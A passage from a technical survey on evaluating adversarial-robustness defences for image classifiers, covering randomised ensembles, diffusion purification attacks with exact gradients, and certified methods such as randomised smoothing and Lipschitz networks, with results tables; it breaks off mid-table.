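| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

The apparent gain of 9 to 15 points became a loss of 3 to 6. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied how often the system used each network, accuracy under ARC was highest when it always used the adversarially trained one. They also gave PGD ten random restarts against the ResNet-20 mixture. This raised the measured accuracy slightly, to 62.95%, although restarts should help an attacker. The restarts did find a higher average loss, but that doesn't always mean more errors. EOT also maximises average loss, so it has the same limitation.

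The result discredits this particular mixture but doesn't refute the idea of mixing. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) followed up in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* by asking when such ensembles are useful and how to train them.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact condition for a gain. Let R be the error rate under attack, by the single-draw rule. For a mixture that picks a classifier h at random,

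$$R(\text{mixture})=\mathbb{E}_h[R(h)]-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\pi(x,y)].$$

The quantity π is the share of classifiers that an attacker could fool individually on that input, minus the largest share that one change could fool together. In the example with A and B, an attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same change, so π = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The mixture always does at least as well as the average of its members. It beats its best member only if π is large enough on average to make up for including the weaker ones. In one of the paper's examples, two straight-line classifiers each have an error rate of 1/3 under attack, while their equal mixture has an error rate of 1/4.

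With only two classes, however, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the mixture. If a randomised system answers +1 with probability s(x), a deterministic classifier can answer +1 whenever s(x) exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the lowest value of s that an attacker can reach from some input of class +1 is 0.7. The randomised system then errs on the attacked input 30% of the time, and the deterministic classifier errs on it for the 30% of thresholds between 0.7 and 1. The same holds for class −1, so the randomised system's error rate equals the deterministic classifier's error rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. At least one threshold must therefore give an error rate no higher than that average. In the example with straight lines, the matching deterministic classifier is not a straight line.

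The argument fails with more than two classes. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, describe five points in a ring, each from a different class. An attacker can move any two neighbouring points to the same place, where a deterministic classifier can give only one label. The classifier can therefore protect at most one point of each neighbouring pair. This limits it to two of the five points, a robust accuracy of 40%. A randomised classifier can give each of the two possible labels half the time wherever neighbours overlap. It then classifies every point correctly with probability 1/2, for a single-draw accuracy of 50%. With two classes, the ring would have to alternate between them and so have an even number of points. A deterministic classifier could then protect every other point and also reach 50%.

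Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct other examples in which the advantage of randomness approaches 50 percentage points. But the best possible classifier can benefit from randomness only where inputs from different classes lie within twice the budget of each other. If none do, a deterministic classifier can be perfectly robust. People can still recognise most CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, so such close pairs are probably uncommon there. Randomness might still help the imperfect networks that developers can train in practice.

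The randomised classifier's advantage in the ring also depends on the single-draw rule. An attacker who can try twice reduces the randomised classifier's accuracy to 0.5² = 25%, below the deterministic classifier's 40%.

### Persistent attackers and the tester's problem

Lucas and colleagues call this effect the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The attacker needs only the label the system returns each time, not gradients or scores.

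One study compared each random defence with a deterministic version that fixes the random seed, so that every input gets the same noise. The two versions have the same average accuracy on one try. On N tries, the random version's accuracy falls to the average of p^N, where p is the chance that it classifies a given input correctly on one try, while the deterministic version's accuracy stays the same. The study tested this on randomised smoothing by running 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image through the classifier and grouping them into votes of different sizes. The random version did worse under repeated attempts at every vote size, including the 100 copies that the defence's designers had used. Larger votes reduce the effect because they bring p closer to 0 or 1 for most images.

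Lucas and colleagues then attacked the random and fixed versions with PGD. For smoothing, the two versions scored the same once the vote included about five copies. For a defence that adds noise and then cleans the image by moving it towards more natural ones, the scores were almost identical. They conclude that robustness in these defences comes mainly from voting or from the cleaning step, not from randomness.

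A diffusion purifier was a partial exception, scoring 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with fresh noise each time. The randomness may provide some protection, or it may have weakened the attack. Fixing the seed also removes smoothing's mathematical guarantee if the attacker knows the noise.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect a randomised defence to have a good deterministic version. If the developer draws enough random values in advance and classifies every input by majority vote over them, the resulting classifier's robustness is, with high probability, closely related to that of the randomised defence. The number of values needed grows with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has.

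Randomness also weakens some of the checks for masked gradients. The loss changes between random draws even when the image stays the same, so a tester can't easily tell whether the loss is smooth. Gradient-free attacks also become much less effective at exposing masking, as happened with Square Attack against Boytsov and colleagues' randomly chosen front ends.

With a deterministic version, a tester can search part of the input space directly. Lucas and colleagues choose between one and six directions around an image and test a regular grid of points along them, within the budget. They then run PGD in the same directions. If the grid contains errors that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading. The table covers the CIFAR-10 images that at least one search found vulnerable to l2 changes of up to 0.5, and gives the share that each search found.

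| Network | Grid | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 95% | 63% | 91% |

PGD with enough restarts found every vulnerable image for the ordinary network but not for k-winners-take-all, whose gradients are known to be misleading. The grid covers at most six of the thousands of directions in an image, so it can reveal gradient masking but can't show that a network is robust. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a randomised defence also evaluate a deterministic version of it.

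## Testing diffusion purifiers and other defences that iterate at inference

Some defences run dozens or hundreds of rounds of computation on every input before classifying it. Many also draw random numbers, so a tester has to average gradients over draws (EOT) and choose a counting rule. Calculating the gradient through so many rounds in the usual way may also take more memory than the computer has. Many published scores for these defences come from attacks that used an approximate gradient, and stronger attacks have since lowered most of those scores substantially.

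### How DiffPure cleans an image

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, the defence that most later work uses as its baseline. It relies on a diffusion model and handles an image x in three stages:

1. Add random noise to x, up to the level that the diffusion model associates with a chosen time t*.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps. At each step the network estimates which direction leads to more probable images, moves the image slightly that way and adds a little fresh noise.
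3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

The first stage is a single calculation,

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon,$$

where ε is Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. With a standard noise schedule and 100 denoising steps, a common setting for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.90. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 41 colour levels, compared with an attack budget of 8.

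Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases. The theorem concerns whole distributions, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular attacked image returns to its own class. Too much noise destroys the image's content. *DiffAttack* (2023), which proposed an attack on these purifiers, found that a moderate amount of noise worked best. With little noise, the attacker could compute gradients more easily, and with a lot, the system misclassified too many clean images.

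The purifier seldom restores the original image exactly. Wang and colleagues mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that the purifiers mostly suppress the changes or turn them in a consistent direction.

### Gradients through a hundred steps

To compute a gradient, a computer normally runs the system forwards, stores the values inside every layer and then works backwards through them. For DiffPure, it would have to store these values for a large network at every denoising step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found that computing the gradient this way through another iterative purifier, for one CIFAR-10 image, no longer fitted on a 16-gigabyte graphics card after 150 steps.

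Nie and colleagues computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process governed by a differential equation. The method solves a second equation in the opposite direction and recreates the intermediate images along the way instead of storing them, so memory use stays constant. The gradient would be exact if the numerical solver made no errors, but these errors can accumulate and point the attack in the wrong direction.

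*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) proposed using a surrogate process to attack diffusion purifiers. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in many short steps or a few long ones, so the attacker replaces the defence's short steps with long ones and computes an ordinary gradient through those. This gives the exact gradient of a slightly different purifier.

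Checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the real purifier by recomputing each step when it is needed:

1. Run all the denoising steps forwards, saving only the image and the random noise at each step.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image.
3. Load the image saved just before the last step and rerun that step with the same noise, this time storing the network's inner values.
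4. Carry the gradient back through the step, then discard the inner values.
5. Do the same for each earlier step until the gradient reaches the input.

If one denoising step turns x_t into x_{t−1} = D(x_t, z_t), where z_t is the saved noise, then step 4 calculates

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\left(\frac{\partial D(x_t,z_t)}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}} .$$

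With checkpointing, the graphics card holds the intermediate values of only one step at a time, but the computation takes about twice as long. In Du and colleagues' tests on DiffPure, an attack with checkpointing took 18 minutes per image, compared with 23 for the adjoint method and 4 for the surrogate.

Checkpointing code can also contain mistakes. In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu report problems in all the earlier implementations they examined. For example, a rounding difference could make the backward pass run the denoising network at slightly different diffusion times from the forward pass. Earlier tests had also averaged too few random draws, because the standard attack code ran them one at a time.

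### DiffPure's falling score

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. They reported that it kept 70.64% accuracy against AutoAttack with adjoint gradients at 8/255. At the time, DiffPure appeared to beat the best adversarially trained networks by up to 5.44 percentage points.

Lee and Kim tested the same design with 200 steps of PGD, averaging gradients over 20 random draws per step. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 74.38% with adjoint gradients but 46.84% with surrogate gradients. Because the type of attack was the same, better gradients probably account for most of the difference. Accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 81.45% under BPDA, which treated the purifier as the identity function. Lee and Kim therefore recommended PGD with EOT over AutoAttack, and direct gradients wherever memory allowed. *ADBM* (2024) still called existing tests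 of DiffPure insufficient, and combined checkpointing with many attack steps and draws.

Du and colleagues used exact gradients and averaged the classifier's scores over 50 purifications of each attacked image. Accuracy fell to 42.75% under Auto-PGD and 41.76% under ordinary PGD. The adjoint attack, rerun on a smaller sample, lowered accuracy only from 93.33% to 91.67%. Accuracy under the surrogate attack was 50.59%, so the surrogate was a much better approximation than the adjoint method but still produced a weaker attack than the exact gradient.

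Kassis and colleagues reported lower figures still, but they used a different classifier for some tests and counted successes differently.

| Study | Gradient | Classifier | Images | Condition for a correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | One purification right | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | WideResNet-28-10 | 512 | One purification right | 46.84% |
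| Du and colleagues | Exact | WideResNet-28-10 | 510 | Average over 50 purifications right | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | WideResNet-28-10 | 256 | All of 20 purifications right | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | WideResNet-70-16 | 256 | Majority of 10 right | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | WideResNet-70-16 | 256 | All of 10 right | 17.19% |

The 17.19% and the 42.75% come from different counting rules, so they don't contradict each other. When the system combines many purifications into one answer, the two groups' results are close (39.45% and 42.75%), even though the groups used different classifiers, images and attacks.

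A score of about 40% is still far above the near-zero score of an ordinary classifier alone. It is similar to the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scores under AutoAttack. DiffPure's clean accuracy is higher than that network's, at 93.33% in Du and colleagues' test compared with 87.3%.

GDMP, a guided version of DiffPure, lost much more. At each denoising step, it pulls the image back towards the original input to preserve its content. But the input contains the attacker's changes, so the pull can restore them too. GDMP scored 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% under Lee and Kim's surrogate attack. Kassis and colleagues measured 16.8% with exact gradients and a majority vote of ten.

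### Energy-based purifiers

An older type of purifier uses a network U that assigns a low number, called the energy, to natural images and a high number to unnatural ones. It moves the input downhill in energy while adding noise:

$$x^{(k+1)}=x^{(k)}-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U\big(x^{(k)}\big)+\eta\,z_k ,$$

where η is the step size and z_k is random noise. Du and colleagues tested a version that takes 1,500 of these steps. Its designers had reported 54.90% accuracy under BPDA with EOT.

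Each purification step already contains a gradient of U, so an attacker who differentiates through it needs the second derivative of U. The original network used leaky ReLU units, whose graph is two straight lines, so their second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Differentiating exactly through a purification step therefore gives the same result as differentiating the identity function, and an attack with exact gradients is no better than BPDA.

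Du and colleagues trained a similar network with smooth units in place of the leaky ones. Its accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under an attack using exact gradients. The lower figure applies only to the smooth network, but the original had similar accuracy under BPDA, which suggests that it scored highly because its gradients were unusable.

### Can an attacker steer the purifier?

The theoretical case for diffusion purifiers is that an adversarial image is an unlikely output. For an ideal purifier, the probability of turning x into a purified image x̂ is

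$$P(\hat x\mid x)\ \propto\ p(\hat x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha(t^*)\,\|\hat x-x\|_2^2}{2\,(1-\alpha(t^*))}\right),$$

where p(x̂) is the density of natural images at x̂. A likely output has to be both natural and close to the input, whereas an image with an attacker's pattern in it is close to the input but not natural.

Kassis and colleagues object that a real purifier only estimates p. The estimate comes from a neural network, whose errors an attacker can exploit like those of any other network. Earlier attackers tended to target the classifier and treat the purifier as a fixed obstacle in front of it. *DiffBreak* proves that an attacker with accurate gradients is in effect attacking the purifier.

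The theorem considers an attacker who changes x to lower the average probability of the correct label y over many random purifications. Every denoising step starts from the output of the one before, so a change to x affects what the denoising network computes at every step. Kassis and colleagues express this by writing the network's weights at time t as θ_t(x), although the stored weights never change. The attack is then equivalent to choosing these input-dependent weights to solve

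$$\max_{\{\theta_t(x)\}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[\Pr(\text{a label other than } y\mid \hat x)\big],$$

where x̂ is the output of a purifier with those weights. The proof rewrites the average over purified images as an average over all the random paths that lead to them. It then swaps the order of averaging and differentiation, so that the attack's gradient is the average gradient along those paths.

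This shows that a purifier does not always return natural images under attack. It does not establish a limit on how far a change of 8/255 can steer the purifier, so experiments are needed to determine whether the attack succeeds.

The theorem suggests that attacks designed to get round a purifier should be unnecessary once the gradients are computed correctly. Kassis and colleagues tested this with corrected versions of two such attacks, DiffAttack and DiffHammer. By majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy was 39.45% under DiffAttack and 38.28% under DiffHammer, compared with 39.45% under standard AutoAttack with exact gradients. GDMP's accuracy was 14.45% under DiffAttack and 25.39% under DiffHammer, compared with 16.8% under the standard attack. The specialised attacks therefore gave little or no advantage.

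MimicDiffusion is the most extreme case of a missing gradient. It generates a new picture from pure noise, using the input only as guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker again needs second derivatives. Machine-learning software doesn't compute these by default, so according to Kassis and colleagues the attack in the original test had no meaningful gradient to follow. MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% accuracy under that attack with a WideResNet-28-10.

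Kassis and colleagues restored the missing path and used 128 purifications both to average gradients and to test the result. Accuracy fell to 2.73% when all 128 answers had to be right, and to 25.78% by majority vote. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, majority-vote accuracy was 27.73%, between 16.8% for GDMP and 39.45% for DiffPure. This comparison is approximate because the GDMP and DiffPure figures come from votes of ten rather than 128.

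The same group also tried an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise hides less well than fine patterns. The attack was limited to an LPIPS score of 0.05 rather than a maximum change per pixel. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look. DiffPure kept about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet, even by majority vote. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure kept only 0.78%. These accuracies are not comparable with those at 8/255, but they are evidence against the claim that purifiers protect against every kind of attack.

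### One purification or many

Earlier papers usually purified each attacked image once and checked the label. Kassis and colleagues call this statistically invalid, because one random purification gives little evidence of how often the system would misclassify that image, and attackers such as spammers can resubmit an input. They recommend that operators purify each input several times and take a vote on the label, and that testers evaluate the result of that vote.

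The objection to relying on a single random purification is right for an individual image. Over several hundred images, purifying each one once still gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of single-purification accuracy. Du and colleagues repeated an attack three times on the same 60 images. Accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with one purification per image, and 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33% with 50.

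Du and colleagues warn against the opposite error of stopping an attack at the first wrong answer, which may be due to chance. In an example they plotted, the loss at that point was much lower than where it later settled. They therefore retest either the last image or the one with the highest loss. With this check, DiffPure's accuracy against *DiffAttack* was 61.57%, whereas the attack's designers had reported 46.88%.

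The warning applies to the 17.19% figure. That attack ran for up to 100 steps, purified the current image ten times at each step and stopped as soon as one purification gave a wrong label. It could therefore make up to 1,000 random purifications per image, so even a 0.1% error rate per purification would let the attack succeed more often than not.

The 17.19% figure is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who can submit every intermediate image. If the attacker prepares a single image and submits it 20 times, the 30.86% in the table is a closer estimate, although that test used the smaller classifier and a shorter attack.

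### How purification papers tested themselves in 2026

Developers of purifiers have taken many of these criticisms into account. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model that needs fewer than 40 steps, so that they can compute full gradients directly. Their purifier adds much more noise than DiffPure. To preserve the picture's content, it pulls the image during denoising towards a random point near the input, because pulling it towards the input itself could restore the attacker's changes. The pull has to stop before denoising ends; in tests without this early stop, accuracy under attack was close to zero.

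*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that hides patches of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. Adversarial changes make the reconstruction much worse, so the purifier adjusts the input in small steps until the network reconstructs it well. The strongest version also fine-tunes this network to help the classifier. On CIFAR-10, both groups tested 512 images with 200 steps of PGD and 20 draws per step, as Lee and Kim had done. Both also ran AutoAttack.

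The table gives their results at 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, along with those of the best adversarially trained network of that size in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison.

| System | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | 59.52% | 71.09% | 59.52% |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | 62.13% | 75.83% | 62.13% |
| Adversarially trained network | 66.01% | 63.38% | 63.38% |

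Both papers compare purifiers with adversarial training under AutoAttack, where the purifiers score much higher. Dou and colleagues chose AutoAttack so that every system would face the same attack, but they acknowledge that it tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models. PGD with EOT is a stronger attack than AutoAttack on the purifiers, but weaker on the adversarially trained network. If each system is judged by its lowest known score, the adversarially trained network is slightly ahead of both purifiers.

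The evidence for the purifiers is stronger on l2 changes of up to 0.5. NADD scores 85.30% under PGD and 81.03% under AutoAttack. The best l2-trained network of the same design in the comparison has a lowest score of 78.80%. Nguyen and colleagues also stress that a purifier works with an existing classifier and isn't trained for one particular norm. Their purifier takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture, and the previous best takes about 47 times as long.

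Nguyen and colleagues also claim that their 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255 is a record for both purification and adversarial training. It is the highest score only among the systems in their table. The best model on RobustBench scores 59.68%, though with a much larger network. They measured the 44.23% with AutoAttack, so PGD with more averaging might lower it. They say that attacks tailored to their noise and correction steps still need study.

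The AMRM-Pure score needs another check. In the published formula, each purification step moves a pixel by a fixed amount in a direction set by the sign of a slope. The derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere, so an exact gradient would pass through the step unchanged, as with the leaky units in the energy-based purifier. If the code follows the formula, an attack that replaces the sign with a smooth function could be much stronger.

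*TARO* (2026) tests its purifier against the smooth, low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*. The attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser to 0.0%, while the paper reports that its own purifier remained substantially more robust. The new purifier also withstood adversarial images crafted against the DiffPure version.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports that purifiers could not remove adversarial changes when the attacker knew the random numbers they used. It concludes that purifiers protect mainly by making the best direction of attack unpredictable, and proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations so that it also learns to remove them. Dou and colleagues list a DiffPure system trained this way at 55.76%.

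### Comparing a defence with the network beneath it

Diffusion purifiers belong to a larger group of defences that adapt to each input. A 2022 study by Croce, Gowal and colleagues found nine of these defences overrated. The study divides such defences into input purification, which changes the image, and model adaptation, which changes the network's weights or internal values. Either kind may use additional networks, random numbers or other images.

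For each defence, they also measured the static network, which is the same classifier without the added step. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, except in the second row, where it is 2/255. Cost is the running time relative to the static network.

| What the defence does at inference | Cost | Reported | Retested | Static network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation that settles at a stable point | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
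| Corrects the network's internal values | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the predicted label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Makes predictions on two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Makes the image look normal to a detector | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
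| Compares altered copies with other images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Denoises with a generative model, averaged over ten runs | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The reported scores combine the classifier's learned robustness with the effect of the added step. Both tests use the same classifier, so subtracting the static network's score isolates the effect of the added step. In the third row, the added step lowers the classifier's score by two points from 63.0%, although the defence's reported score is 65.70%.

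Of the five defences built on an already robust network, four made it worse and one left it unchanged. The other four were built on static networks with little or no robustness. Three of them added between 3.7 and 5.6 points, and the generative denoiser added 33.7. Lee and Kim later obtained almost the same score for that denoiser, 33.48%. DiffPure also belongs in this group, since nearly all of its 42.75% comes from the purifier and its noise rather than from the classifier.

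Subtracting the static network's score from the defended system's is more likely to overstate the defence's benefit than to understate it. Both scores are upper bounds, but standard attacks are reliable on a static network, whereas a better attack might still lower the defended system's score.

The defence in the fourth row could not have helped in principle. It changes the image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts. The label stays the same, so any image that fools the classifier alone also fools the defended system. The extra confidence only flattened the loss that attackers were trying to follow. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only labels, the two systems scored exactly the same. Adversarial images computed on the classifier alone lowered the accuracy of both to 63.7%.

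Some scores were inflated because AutoAttack's software returns the original image when an attack fails, instead of its best attempt. Several research groups had run AutoAttack on a robust static network and then tested their defended system on the resulting images, most of which were unaltered. The defence in the first row scored 60.9% under this procedure, but 52.2% on an attack's best attempts.

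Removing the randomness can separate its effect from that of the optimisation. Croce and colleagues did this for the defence in the eighth row by fixing the random seed, and accuracy fell from 58.4% to 56.4%. Randomness therefore accounted for about two points, and with the optimisation alone, the classifier was three points less accurate than without the defence.

A defence can improve on the static network and still be a poor use of computing time. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the detector-based defence in the seventh row raised accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% at a budget of 12/255. Croce and colleagues noted that ordinary adversarial training easily gives more than 40% on the same task, with no extra computation at inference.

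## Randomised defences with a mathematical guarantee

Like DiffPure, randomised smoothing adds noise to the input, and many recent versions also use a diffusion model. Unlike with DiffPure, researchers have proved a limit on what any attacker can do to it. The proof gives each image a certified radius, the distance within which no change to the image can alter the system's prediction. A system's certified accuracy at a given distance is the share of test images that it classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

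### A vote over noisy copies

Smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image x, the system adds Gaussian noise to every colour value and runs f on the result. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most common label. With unlimited repetitions, this gives

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Lécuyer and colleagues had already proved that such a vote withstands small changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. If f gives the most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g gives the same label to x + δ for every δ with an l2 length below

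$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale and f gives the right label on 99% of noisy copies. The runner-up label then gets at most 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. Within that radius, an attacker could change one colour value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by about nine levels each.

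### Why the attack doesn't matter

The proof compares the noisy copies of the original image with those of the attacked one.

1. The noisy copies of x form a cloud of points centred on x. In the example, f mislabels at most 1% of this cloud.
2. Changing x by δ moves the whole cloud by δ and leaves its shape the same. The points that f mislabels stay where they are.
3. The attacker wins only if those points make up at least half of the moved cloud.
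4. The worst possible f makes its errors where the moved cloud is densest compared with the original one. For Gaussian noise, this ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore makes all its errors beyond a flat border at right angles to δ, and 1% of the original cloud lies past that border if it is 2.326σ from x.
5. The moved cloud is half wrong only when its centre reaches the border, which takes a change of length 2.326σ, or 1.16.

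For any shorter change, f still labels at least a share Φ(2.326 − ‖δ‖/σ) of the copies correctly.

| Length of the change | Lowest possible share of right labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% |
| 1.0 | 62.8% |
| 1.16 | 50% |

The argument holds for every classifier f with these vote shares and every δ of a given length. It doesn't use gradients, so masked gradients can't inflate the result.

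No one can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because f might be the worst case in step 4. Real networks are usually not the worst case, so g often withstands larger changes than its certificate covers. Cohen and colleagues showed that if f is linear, smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged and R is the true distance to the border. The first result matches Gao and colleagues' one-dimensional model, in which a vote over many draws restored the undefended classifier.

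### What a finite sample can certify

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

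Even if all n copies get the same label, the true p_A could be slightly below 1. With an allowed error probability of α, the bound is then α^(1/n), so no certificate can exceed

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

The table gives the radii for noise of 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Radius if 99% get the right label | Radius if all do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
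| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.15 | 1.91 |

The 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample of noise produces too large a radius for a given image. On average, at most one in 1,000 certificates should be wrong. An attacker can't raise this chance by searching harder for a perturbation δ, because it depends only on the noise drawn during certification.

A deployed system also has to estimate its vote, but predicting a label takes fewer copies than certifying it. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per prediction with 100 copies and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Although the certificate protects against a wrong label, an attacker working close to the certified radius can still push the vote towards an even split and make the system abstain often.

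### A diffusion denoiser with a proof

An ordinary network can't recognise most images under this much noise, so its vote shares would be too low to certify anything useful. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images and certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) kept an existing classifier and put a specially trained denoiser in front of it. The theorem holds for any f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier together.

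In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a public diffusion model as the denoiser. For each noisy copy, they found the diffusion time with a matching noise level, ran the denoiser once, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier that scores 88.6% on clean ImageNet images. They used 10,000 copies per image and did not retrain either model.

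| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The best earlier result at a radius of 0.5 was 57%. The two scores most often quoted from this work, 71.1% and 54.3%, come from systems with different noise levels. The zeros appear because sampling limits the certified radius. Even when all 10,000 copies get the same label, the radius is at most 3.2σ, which is 0.80 for the first row and 1.60 for the second.

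Ordinary classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy under an l2 attack of size 0.5, so almost all of the 71.1% comes from the noise, the denoiser and the vote. Preprocessing and randomness can give a system real robustness, and here the evidence doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. Mistakes by the denoiser lower p_A and shrink the certificate.

Running the denoiser once also gave better accuracy than the usual many-step process, which adds fresh noise at each step and tends to invent details that might make the classifier recognise a different object. A many-step method without fresh noise did better still. With noise of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it raised a WideResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, have since used tools from differential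 privacy to certify a many-step process that adapts its denoising to the input.

### What the certificate describes

A smoothing certificate applies to g and gives very little information about f near the image. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so noise of 0.5 moves it about 194 (0.5 × √150,528). The certified radius in the example is 1.16. Practically none of the noisy copies fall within that radius, so f could mislabel every point there, including the original image, without noticeably changing p_A.

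Cohen and colleagues note that the smoothed classifier "is not itself a neural network". The guarantee no longer applies if an operator removes the noise and the vote. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the whole system's accuracy under informed attack. This bound holds despite the randomness, which is why RobustBench's maintainers exempt provable defences from their general criticism of randomised ones.

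### Networks certified by design

Other certificates describe the network itself. CLEVER divides the margin between two class scores by an estimate of the steepest slope nearby. Developers can instead build the network so that its slope can't exceed a known limit, called a Lipschitz bound. They calculate this limit by bounding how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs and multiplying those bounds.

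For an ordinary network, the product is too large to be useful. Thirty layers that each stretch distances by up to 1.5 give a bound of about 190,000. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they only rotate or reflect their input, so each has a factor of exactly one. If the whole network has a bound of one, the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2 per unit of l2 distance. An image with top scores of 2.0 and 1.3 then has a certified radius of 0.7/√2, or 0.49. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, emphasise that this requires only a single run of the network. It involves no noise or confidence level.

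These networks have been hard to scale. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, attribute much of the difficulty to the computation needed to keep large matrices orthogonal during training. They reduced this computation with an update that starts from an orthogonal matrix and rotates it slightly. They also replaced convolutions with shifts, which move some features to neighbouring positions and preserve lengths exactly. These changes let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, and accuracy on ImageNet kept rising with size.

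### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table compares ImageNet results at l2 radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. Each smoothing figure is the best over several noise levels, so figures in the same row can come from different systems.

| Source | What the certificate covers | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
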